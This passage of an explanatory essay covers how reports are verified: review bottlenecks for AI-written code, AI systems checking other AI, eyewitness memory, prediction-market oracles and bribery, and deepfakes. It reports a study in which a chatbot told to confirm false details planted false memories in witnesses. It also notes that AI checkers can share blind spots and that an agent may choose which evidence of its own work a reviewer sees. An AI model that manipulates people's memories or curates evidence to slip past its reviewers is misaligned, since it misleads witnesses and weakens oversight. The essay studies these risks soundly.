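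The reviewers seem to have been stretched. The typical reviewer consistently commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. He and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck, and their evidence is strong for this company.

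However, they found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of the total. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) describes what later happens to agent-written code as largely unstudied.

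Catalini and colleagues could reply that their model predicts this, because the damage from unchecked work stays hidden until the delay has passed. They may be right, but then stable revert rates can't be evidence against their model. The same rates would also fit a company whose reviewers used to read many harmless changes that didn't need human review. Telling these explanations apart would require following the code for years and comparing changes that people had reviewed with similar changes that they hadn't.

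The company is also unusual in that it put no limits on spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues are more confident that AI increased output than about how much. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and that other changes over the period account for the rest of the doubling. Their data do not include the cost of a check, so they cannot test Catalini's formula itself.

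### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% once developers also had interactive coding agents, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

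The software that reached users grew much less than coding activity did. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180%, while projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-link hypothesis, which holds that output depends heavily on the slowest step. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. To see what 0.25 implies, take a standard production formula that gives AI effort A and human effort H equal weight:

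output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, so this example shouldn't be taken as an explanation of the measured 30%. It does show how quickly extra AI effort stops helping when people still have to do an essential part of the work.

Something other than checking may be the bottleneck. Between writing code and releasing an app, people also decide what to build, agree on the design, fit the parts together and deal with customers. Some of the extra commits may have had little value. The flat usage suggests another limit, since people have only so much time for new apps, however well tested. The study is therefore stronger evidence that human work in general limits software production than that verification in particular does.

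The two studies measure different stages of development. One company doubled the code it merged, while developers across GitHub released only 30% more, and merging comes before release. The company also merged more code partly by having people review less of it, which is one way to remove a human bottleneck. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to deal with some of the remaining bottlenecks.

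### AI that checks AI

If people can't keep up, AI could do the checking too. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects this to happen in academic publishing, because a single author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos thinks that AI will eventually both write and review papers, and that researchers should plan for this now. The prediction is reasonable, but AI reviewing could become normal even if the reviews are poor.

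Catalini and colleagues include AI checking in their model. A firm pays for whichever check is cheaper, the human one at w × t_fb / S or the automated one at ξ / K, where ξ is the amount of computation a check needs and K is again computing power. As computing power grows, the automated check becomes almost free. If it costs 10 per task in the first example, the budget of 300 covers all three tasks, and the firm can report that it verifies everything. But the truth about the slowest task still takes 40 units of time to show.

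They reply that AI systems share blind spots. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pieces of work contain a serious error, and a checker misses one error in five, so 20 get through. A second checker with the same miss rate would leave only 4 if its misses were unrelated to the first checker's. If it overlooked 80% of the errors the first one missed, 16 would remain. A checker with exactly the same blind spots would leave all 20, but the firm would feel safer because two checkers had passed the work.

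Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about how models learn. They object to methods that compare AI with AI and have no external ground truth. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer. This removes random slips, but the model will repeat a mistake it learned in training every time. Another is to have one model grade another's answer, but the grader can have its own biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

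This objection is too sweeping if it includes AI checkers that use outside tests. An AI checker can run a program and see whether it crashes, or submit a proof to software that checks each step by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on what either model learned in training. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models' apparent success at correcting their own reasoning disappeared without outside feedback. The objection is strongest when the checker only reads the work and gives an opinion, although even a good test can miss faults nobody thought to test for.

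*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for an AI reviewer and a human. Adding a second AI reviewer therefore brings fewer new points than adding a person.

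That supports the worry about shared blind spots only indirectly. Reviewers who agree may have found the same real fault, and the study's figure covers the criticisms they made, not the errors they all missed. When the AI reviewers raised a point that no human had, the scientists judged it correct 81.8% of the time. Human reviewers alone would have missed many of these points.

Opinions of AI reviews were similarly mixed at AAAI-26, a large AI research conference that added them to its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and programme committee members in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. The last two figures reflect opinions about what a person would have noticed, so they are weaker evidence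 than a count of known errors.

Catalini and colleagues represent shared blind spots with a penalty that multiplies the rate of drift when AI checks AI. They assume that the penalty is much greater than 1 but do not estimate it, and it probably differs from task to task. If it is small, cheap AI checks could relieve most of the shortage of human checking, but if it is large, firms would appear to verify more while more errors got through.

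Some blind spots come from the evidence rather than from training. If the association asks a second agent to check the first one's decision about the roof, both will read the same file, so even an agent from a different developer can't tell whether the roofer laid the felt. The association can't afford to lift slates on every roof, but it could send its surveyor to a random one in twenty. It would then learn how often its agents, including the ones that check the others, approve bills for felt that isn't there, but not which of the unchecked roofs had torn felt.

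## How accurate is a human report of an event?

Suppose a neighbour across the street watched the roofer on Tuesday, and the housing association's agent asks her about it a week later. She saw part of the job, remembers part of what she saw, and puts it into words that fit the question. The agent then files her words under a heading like "felt replaced". Errors can enter through perception, memory, retelling or classification, even if the neighbour is honest and under no pressure.

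A witness can accurately report only what she perceived. From across the street, new felt may look much like old felt, and the neighbour can't report what the roofer did while she was making tea. Her condition during the event also affects her accuracy. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 27 eyewitness studies in which very high stress during an event made witnesses less accurate. In another study, military personnel went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation as part of their training. Despite that training, they were later vulnerable to false information about who had interrogated them.

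The evidence on whether alcohol makes witnesses less accurate is mixed. People who were drunk when they watched a staged theft were more likely to accept a false suggestion a week later. But an analysis that pooled several studies found that drunk witnesses did not recall significantly more wrong details.

### What people learn afterward

Memories fade, and people often fill the gaps with things they learned later. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. In a typical experiment, participants watch the same event, some then receive a false detail about it, and all take a memory test.

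In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Viewers gave higher speeds when the question used "smashed" instead of "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none.

The psychologist Rolf Zwaan is preparing to repeat this study in about 20 languages. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, he writes that Loftus recently recalled that viewers may have heard glass breaking. If so, they had some reason to infer that glass was on the road. But a sound that both groups heard wouldn't explain why one group remembered glass more often.

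A misled witness might also remember the event correctly but say what she thinks the experimenter wants to hear. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested this by repeating a 1978 experiment. Participants watched a car accident made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second session they saw statements from other supposed witnesses, some of which gave the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants picked the correct sign less often than the others. The researchers then ran a version with four possible answers, in which participants bet points on their choice and so had a reason to report what they remembered. The misinformation effect was smaller in this version but did not disappear.

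If the neighbour is only going along with what the tenant told her, someone relying on her report might still learn what she saw by asking a better question. But no later question will recover it if the tenant's account has replaced her own memory.

Warnings can reduce the misinformation effect. Loftus and colleagues describe a 2014 analysis in which warning people after they had received false information cut the effect by nearly half, though the benefit ranged from none to complete protection. A 1979 experiment suggested that one blatant falsehood would make people more wary of subtler ones. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated the test in two experiments and did not find this protection.

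Suggestion can even produce false memories of whole events. In a 1995 study, Loftus and Pickrell worked with relatives to persuade people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. About a quarter came to remember all or part of the event. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the study with a plan they had registered in advance, and found that 35% of participants formed a false memory (*Lost in the mall again*, 2023). Mock jurors were highly likely to believe that the event had happened and that the person really remembered it.

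These counts depend on what researchers accept as a memory. In a 2015 study, 70% of participants appeared to remember committing a crime in adolescence that never happened. Other researchers recoded the data and classified only 26% as having false memories and another 43% as having false beliefs. Critics have also argued that some people in the mall studies were recalling real details from their own past. Defenders reply that false memories usually contain real fragments, because people rebuild the past from pieces. Both may be right, since a person can remember a real fright in a shop and still be wrong about when it happened and who was there.

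An analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to plant a memory, with 423 participants in total, put the rate of false memories at about 30%. The researchers often used several interviews, and the event they suggested was usually from childhood, so this is not an error rate for a neighbour who is asked only to recall last Tuesday.

### When a confident witness is right

DNA tests in the United States have cleared several hundred wrongly convicted people. In roughly 70% of those cases, an eyewitness had identified the wrong person. We can't infer from this how often eyewitnesses are wrong in general, because the sample includes only wrongful convictions, most of which we should expect to involve misleading evidence, and leaves out all the cases in which a witness picked the right person.

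The psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in a 2017 review that courts should consider how confident witnesses were when they first identified the suspect, rather than how confident they are at trial. Many witnesses who were certain at trial had hesitated at the first identification. By the trial, a witness may have seen the suspect's face several more times and learned that the police agreed with her choice.

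Wixted and Wells concluded that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police record it at the first identification and run the lineup well. The lineup should contain only one suspect, who should not stand out. The witness should know that the culprit may be absent, and the officer in charge should not know which person is the suspect. In experiments that met such conditions, people who identified a suspect with high confidence were nearly always right, while those with low confidence were wrong much more often.

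This defence of memory is compatible with most of Loftus's results, because her experiments test people after they have received false information, while Wixted and Wells describe people who have not yet received any. A second lineup can't return a witness to that earlier state, because the witness may recognise the suspect from the first one.

The remaining disagreement is largely about practice. Police may not meet all the conditions, and a witness may have talked to others before the first lineup. Also, if most lineups contained only innocent people, more of the confident identifications would be wrong.

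The association should ask the neighbour about the roof early, before she discusses it with the tenant. It should record her first answer in her own words and note how sure she was. If she sounds more certain a month later, that is little extra evidence unless she has looked at the roof again.

### Chatbot interviewers and edited pictures

An AI agent that questions witnesses can introduce errors into their reports. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. One group then had no interview. The others answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, either in a written survey or from a chatbot. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had arrived on foot.

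One chatbot only read out the questions. The other used the language model GPT-4 to comment on each answer, and its instructions were to confirm the false details. Everyone took a memory test the same day and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group reported.

| Type of interview | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
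| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

One participant told the commenting chatbot that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that few people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo that did not exist.

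People in that group were also more confident in their false memories than people who had no interview, both at first and a week later. But the gap in the rate of false memories narrowed over the week from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the group without an interview had more false memories by then. This may be because the memory test mentioned the false details, so everyone had encountered them by the second session.

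The experiment is good evidence that an interviewer who confirms falsehoods does more harm than a misleading form. It is weaker evidence about chatbots in general, because the researchers told this one to mislead. No group had a human interviewer who gave the same feedback, so we can't tell whether a person would have done less damage. An agent could still mislead a witness without being told to. If its file contains the roofer's invoice, it might ask the neighbour, "What time did he start laying the new felt?" and then thank her for confirming that he laid it.

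Altered pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs in two minutes. After a short game of Pac-Man, each person saw a second set. For some groups, AI had altered 12 of the pictures in this set, for example by changing a woman's expression. The researchers then asked what had been in the originals.

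People who saw the original pictures again gave wrong answers about 2.3 of the 12 pictures on average, compared with 3.8 for people who saw edited pictures and 4.6 for people who saw AI-generated videos of the edited pictures. People who saw videos made from the unedited pictures averaged 2.8 errors, which was not clearly different from the first group. Confidence in false memories averaged 5.4 out of 7 for the videos of edited pictures and 4.5 for the originals.

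Part of this difference may exist because the comparison group saw the correct pictures twice. A group that saw the originals only once would probably have made more errors, so the edits may have done less harm than it appears. The participants were also remembering strangers' photographs from a few minutes earlier, so the results may not apply to scenes from their own lives. But the edited pictures were labeled as AI-enhanced, and the changes still entered people's memories.

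In a third experiment by the same group, a chatbot slipped subtle misinformation into conversations, according to MIT Media Lab. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the misleading chatbots produced the most false memories and also made people less confident in their accurate memories. Chan and colleagues had found no such loss of confidence.

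No independent team appears to have repeated any of these experiments yet, and Loftus co-authored both the robbery and the photograph studies. The nearest outside evidence comes from University College Cork in Ireland, where researchers showed deepfaked film clips to nearly 440 people. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that the clips altered about half of the participants' recollections. Loftus and colleagues conclude that deepfakes can create false memories but may be no better at it than older methods, such as a convincing story.

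### One witness, two witnesses, three

An event that was very unlikely to begin with can remain improbable even after an accurate witness reports it. Suppose a chimney pot fell into the street at 1% of the houses where the association had roofers. At each house, the agent asks a witness whether a chimney pot fell, and witnesses answer correctly 90% of the time, whether or not one did.

Suppose a pot fell at 100 of 10,000 houses, and one witness at each house is asked whether a pot fell there. If witnesses are right 90% of the time, 90 of the witnesses at the 100 houses will say yes, but so will 990 of the witnesses at the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 1,080 yeses, or about 8%, are correct.

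Now add a second witness at each house who saw the scene independently. Both say yes at 81 of the 100 houses where a pot fell and at 99 of the others, so two reports raise the probability to 81/180, or 45%. With a third independent witness the figures are about 73 and 10, which gives 88%. In general, each independent yes multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9:

odds after *n* independent reports = (1/99) × 9ⁿ

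The witnesses' independence matters a great deal. If the second witness didn't look and repeats what the first one said, she says yes at all 1,080 houses where the first one did. The agent has two reports for each of those houses, but the probability that a pot fell is still 8%. The multiplier for her report is 1/1, because she would say the same thing whether or not a pot fell.

Real witnesses are often only partly independent. If the second witness repeats the first half the time and otherwise relies on what she saw, she agrees with 95% of the correct reports and 55% of the wrong ones. Two reports then bring the probability to only about 14%, compared with 45% if the witnesses were independent. Witnesses can also make the same error without speaking to each other, for instance if both were looking through heavy rain.

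The 8% reflects a high rate of false alarms, and a report of a rare event is much more credible when that rate is lower. One person in ten might wrongly say yes to a leading question about a fallen chimney pot, but far fewer would mention one by mistake if the agent asked only, "What did you see on Tuesday?" If one witness in 1,000 would do so, and 90% of those who saw it would mention it, a single report raises the probability that it fell from 1% to about 90%. An open question can therefore help more than a second witness, and it is less likely than a leading question to plant a memory.

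### What the log missed

An agent usually has records as well as witnesses. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) studied what records and witnesses each contribute when one worker takes over from another. Thirteen students played a computer game set in a hospital-like building. Each spent ten minutes fetching items and carrying messages for five patients, interrupted by a memory puzzle, and then had five minutes to write a report for whoever would continue the job.

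The game's log recorded exactly when a player entered a room, picked up an item or delivered it. It did not record what the characters said, so it missed many of the patients' requests and the hints about where to find things. The players could report these, along with their plans, but they left things out and misremembered names and places.

Bishop and colleagues built software that merged the two accounts, tracked which source supported each fact and flagged contradictions. A language model then wrote a new report from the software's output. No second player took over, so the researchers scored the reports using a model of the game to estimate how much searching each would save the next player and how much effort its errors would waste.

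The median saving was 549 units for the merged reports and 159 for the players' own. The merged reports also saved more than reports based on the log alone, but they contained more errors. The median cost of misinformation was zero for the log alone, 46 for the merged reports and 136 for the players' own. The log could show that a player had put a patient in the wrong room, but it contained nothing that could contradict a false memory of a conversation.

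Whether adding the human report was worthwhile depends on how harmful misinformation is compared with missing information. Bishop and colleagues also calculated a combined penalty, in which misinformation counted three times as much as missing information. The log alone did better, with a median penalty of 275 against 370 for the merged reports. They chose the factor of three by hand and sensibly drew no conclusions from the total. A hospital might well want to weight false statements even more heavily.

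A stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, reduced the problem. The combined cost of the merged reports fell to 233, and it was 203 when the model instead read the log and the player's report together. Bishop and colleagues give no result for that model with the log alone, so it isn't clear whether the human reports had become a net benefit.

The researchers warn that their design may exaggerate how much people add, because they deliberately kept dialogue out of the log. A workplace that records more would rely less on people's memories. The design may also understate what people add, because the game's log was always correct. Real records can be stale or wrong, and a person may be the one who notices.

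The scoring also didn't cover the advice and experience that players passed on, such as a tip to concentrate on one patient at a time. On average, these made up 35% of the clauses in their reports. They could be useful to a successor, but they didn't report events, and nobody could check them against the state of the game.

### Seeing a slate, judging a roof

A surveyor who writes "four slates move when I push them" is reporting an observation. If she writes "the repair is defective", she is also applying a standard. Another surveyor could feel the same four slates move and call the repair acceptable, even if both of them observed and remembered the slates correctly.

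In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that machine learning researchers often overlook such choices. One of their examples is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had an image of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. A new crater could therefore go unlabelled because no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact.

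The choice of categories also affects how accurate a system appears. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. When they merged the types into five broader classes and trained it again, accuracy rose to 92%. Which model is more useful depends on whether a rover's planners need the finer distinctions.

Expert reports can also be inaccurate. Högberg and colleagues object to treating an expert as an "oracle" who is always right or a "sensor" who records without interpreting. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same scan, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of it. A majority vote produces a single label but hides the disagreement from anyone who uses the label later.

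These examples don't fully support their title if we apply it to events. A meteorite either struck a given spot between two dates or it didn't, whatever anyone later called the crater. The claim is much more persuasive about datasets, their main subject, because somebody had to decide what to measure and how to name it.

An observation can be impossible to recover from its label. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers cautiously put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. The dataset doesn't preserve which species were unknown. The association can avoid this problem by recording "four slates move" along with "defective". If it later changes its standard for repairs, it can apply the new one without inspecting the roof again.

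The table sets out where witnesses tend to do well and badly.

| Part of the report | Witnesses tend to do well with | Witnesses tend to do badly with |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Things they had a clear view of and were attending to | Details they glimpsed, or saw under extreme stress |
| Memory | Recent events they describe before hearing other accounts | Small details after a delay, a leading question or an edited picture |
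| Identifying a person | A confident first choice from a fair lineup | A hesitant choice, even if they become certain later |
| Retelling | What they volunteer in answer to an open question | Yes-or-no questions that contain a false detail |
| Working on a task | Requests, conversations and plans that no log recorded | Exact times, and names and places when they are juggling several jobs |
| Classification | Concrete descriptions, such as "four slates move" | Labels with unclear boundaries, such as "defective" |

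## What if the witness lies or the recording is fake?

The neighbour gains nothing from what she says about the roof, but the roofer might gain by lying. He could bill £300 for felt he didn't lay, and perhaps nobody else would know. Suppose the association's payment program releases his money whenever the job file contains the entry "felt laid". The program can apply this rule correctly to every job and still pay for missing felt, because the rule depends on someone making the entry honestly.

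People who build blockchains call this the oracle problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that moves money when certain conditions hold. The computers can check every sum and signature, but Rock'n'Block's *Inside UMA Oracle* explains that they can't confirm events outside the ledger, such as an election result. An oracle is whatever supplies that fact, whether a person, a vote or a data feed.

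### How Polymarket decides what happened

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people buy shares in the outcome of an event. Each share pays $1 if that outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. For most events the oracle is UMA, a system in which people who hold a particular cryptocurrency token vote on disputed answers. Polymarket's documentation sets out the procedure:

1. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750.
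2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
3. A dispute opens a second round, with a new proposal and another chance to challenge it.
4. A second dispute leads to 24–48 hours of debate, in which people submit evidence on the chat service Discord.
5. Token holders then vote, which takes about 48 hours.

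CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote* reports that voters first commit to an answer and reveal it later, and that people with more tokens have more votes. According to The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*, voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. This rewards voters for predicting the majority, so it gives them a reason to vote for the true answer only if they expect the majority to do the same.

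Nobody in this procedure has to have been at the event. The voters are reviewers who judge whatever evidence reaches them.

The bond works well against careless proposals. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* lists a $2 reward for a correct proposal. A proposer who has probability *q* of losing the $750 bond can expect to make 2(1 − *q*) − 750*q* dollars, which is positive only if *q* is below 2/752, or about 0.27%. But the bond hardly deters someone with a large bet. If a false answer would win her $50,000, proposing it is profitable on average unless the chance of a successful challenge is above 98.5%. The market's accuracy then depends on the challengers and, after them, the voters.

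Some UMA voters bet on the markets they vote on. Barron's (2026) found two who stood to profit if a market about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping resolved to "No", and both voted "No". This is a conflict of interest but doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, since someone who sincerely expects a "No" may well bet on it too. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports that a prominent voter known as "Scout" admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them. It also reports more than 1,150 disputed markets so far in 2026, more than in all of 2025. The voters are anonymous (Bloomberg, *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders*, 2025), so they have less reputation to lose than a named witness.

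Some doubtful answers have passed through the whole procedure and still been accepted. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) describes a bet that paid out as "Yes" although there was no official agreement. Users suspected a large token holder of manipulating the vote, while Polymarket defended the process. CryptoSlate reports that a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025 resolved to "Yes" though nobody had released any documents.

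Other disputes are about what words mean. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* describes traders arguing over whether an agreement was permanent enough to meet a bet's terms. Another witness could not have settled that argument.

### An explosion near Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, something exploded in a forested area about 500 metres from homes near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, The Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that a missile had hit open ground and injured nobody. He had not seen it land and relied on the rescue services and footage of the blast.

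Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Its rules said that missiles Israel intercepted would not count, "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage." The answer was therefore "Yes" if the explosion came from a live warhead that had got through, and "No" if it came from the remains of an intercepted missile.

Fabian's wording mattered because of that clause. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) reports that the Israeli military's daily summary mentioned no missile strikes, and that "No" would win if nobody could confirm one within 48 hours. Fabian's short post gave people betting on "Yes" the confirmation they needed.

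In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026), Fabian describes how people betting on "No" tried to get him to change his report. At first, strangers sent polite emails asking him to change "missile" to "interceptor debris". Someone circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to promise the correction. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have a bet and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

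Then a man calling himself Haim wrote that if Fabian made them lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you." Haim mentioned Fabian's parents and neighbourhood, and sent messages counting down the minutes Fabian had left to change the story. Fabian told The Washington Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered to most people, but decided that the bettors would then come back with other demands. He went to the police, and told NPR (2026) that they had identified the sender. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

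Fabian put the amount wagered at more than $14 million. The Washington Post found that only about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. The $14 million probably counts all trading, so it may include the same dollar many times. Either way, most of the money arrived after the explosion, when bettors could still hope to change what the voters believed had fallen near Beit Shemesh.

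The evidence favours Fabian's account. He thought the blast was too large for a fragment, and said the military had verbally confirmed that it was a warhead. Particle's *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story* says the military later confirmed there had been no interception, but Particle is a news aggregator, and a military spokesperson had nothing to add when The Washington Post asked. Traders mostly agreed with Fabian. Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026) reports that the price on 15 March implied a 99.75% chance of "Yes". Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* says the market had by then come out as "Yes" twice and was waiting for UMA's final decision.

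### The price of a false answer

Suppose five reporters decide an outcome by majority. Each faces a $1,000 penalty for lying, but auditors catch only half of all lies. A briber has to sway three reporters, each of whom would expect to lose $500 by lying. The bribes therefore cost about

3 × ½ × $1,000 = $1,500

This protects a $1,000 bet quite well but hardly protects a $1 million bet. To make the bribes cost $1 million, the association or market would have to raise the penalty to about $667,000 per reporter, or keep it at $1,000 and use about 4,000 reporters.

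The calculation assumes that people will lie whenever it pays, but many witnesses won't. Fabian refused both money and threats. But the calculation can also overstate the cost of corruption. A threat costs almost nothing if the police don't trace it. And if all five reporters get their information from the same journalist, the bettors need to sway only him.

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a bribe that might cost nothing. Suppose each voter earns $100 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $101 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. Lying then pays more whatever the other voters do. If they are honest, a voter who lies earns $101 instead of $100, and if they lie, a voter who lies earns $100 instead of nothing. If everyone believes the promise and lies, the false answer wins and the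 briber owes nothing.

Real voters might not trust an anonymous briber to pay. They may also hold tokens that would lose value if people stopped trusting the system, so a voter with many tokens has some reason to vote honestly. That reason is weaker when the voter has more money at stake in a single bet than in the tokens.

### Paying witnesses to agree

Penalties for lying require someone who can find out the truth. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Their method, peer prediction, pays each witness according to how well her report predicts what another witness will say.

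Suppose two witnesses look at the same roof. Half of all roofs are sound, and each witness judges a roof correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. If the first sees a sound roof, the probability that the second does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The system uses this to turn the first witness's report into a forecast. If she reports "sound", it forecasts a 68% chance that the second will say "sound", and if she reports "faulty", it forecasts 32%. It then pays her

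£10 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²]

where *p* is the probability that the forecast gave to the second witness's actual report.

| What the witnesses do | Average pay |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | £7.82 each |
| One lies and the other is honest | £6.53 for the liar |
| Both say "sound" whatever they see | £8.98 each |

If the second witness is honest, the first earns most by being honest too. This makes the method attractive, because nobody has to inspect the roof again. But the witnesses earn even more by agreeing to say "sound" every time. Neither would want to break the agreement, because a witness who says "faulty" while the other says "sound" gets only £5.38.

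Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) deals with part of this problem. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a higher score:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. If 70% of people say "sound" when the predicted share was 60%, "sound" scores about 0.15 and "faulty" about −0.29. If everyone says "sound" and predicts that everyone will, the score is log(1/1), or zero, so this part of the payment gives them no reason to be unanimous.

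But if everyone swaps "sound" and "faulty" in both their answers and their predictions, they earn exactly the scores that honest people would have earned. A formula that uses only the reports therefore can't detect the swap. Strangers would find this hard to arrange, but members of the same chat group might not.

Occasional inspections make collusion less attractive. In the example of the two witnesses, suppose a surveyor checks one report in twenty and fines any witness whose report was wrong. A witness who saw a fault earns £3.60 more by joining the other in saying "sound". Since witnesses are right 80% of the time, the surveyor would contradict that lie in 80% of inspections and an honest "faulty" in 20%. Lying therefore raises the chance of a fine by 60 percentage points if the report is inspected, or 3 percentage points overall. A fine of more than £120 makes honesty the better choice,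 even if the other witness always lies.

### Can a sensor replace the witness?

Nobody can bribe or threaten a damp sensor, which is an advantage over a journalist. Polymarket already settles some bets with automatic data. Its markets on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall rely on a price feed from a company called Chainlink, so nobody has to propose, dispute or vote on the outcome.

A sensor can still give a misleading answer if someone changes what it measures. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a study of about 16,000 five-minute bitcoin contracts. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on Binance, a large exchange, in the last seconds before contracts settled. A trader with a big enough bet could push up the real price just before the feed recorded it, collect the winnings and let the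 price fall back. CryptoNexa relies on press coverage of the study, but if its account is right, the feed accurately recorded a price that traders had manipulated.

Polymarket's documentation now describes the feed as an average over time. With a 60-second average, a trader who pushes the price up by $60 for five seconds moves the result by only $5. Averaging makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

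The roofer could stage his evidence far more easily. He could unroll a strip of felt, photograph it, roll it up again and use it at the next house. The photograph would be unedited and taken with a genuine camera. The association could make this harder by asking him without warning, while he is on the roof, to film himself walking its whole length.

A sensor also needs calibration, which means comparing it with an instrument known to be accurate. Suppose the association sends someone to a loft when the timber reaches 20% moisture, but the sensor has drifted and reads 4 points too low. Timber at 23% then reads as 19%, so the association sends nobody. More readings from the same sensor won't reveal the drift. The association has to trust whoever last calibrated it, and trust that nobody has since moved it to a drier corner.

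A robot that could lift slates would remove some of these difficulties. It could choose a slate at random, so the roofer would not know where to put his strip of felt. For a question like this, it might be a better witness than a passer-by, and perhaps as good as the surveyor. But if the roofing company controlled the robot, the association would again be relying on someone with an interest in the answer. The same concern arises when an AI agent chooses which pictures of its own work a reviewer sees.

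Some facts are also hard to determine from a recording. A dashboard camera near Beit Shemesh filmed the explosion, but bettors who had seen the video still disagreed about whether Israel had intercepted the missile. Radar records might have settled the matter, but outsiders would have had to trust the military's account of them.

### Spotting a fake

With synthetic video, the roofer could fake the job without laying any felt. In *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on how well people recognise deepfakes. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% they would get by guessing. They correctly judged 57% of videos and 53% of images. Training, or help from software, raised the average to about 65%.

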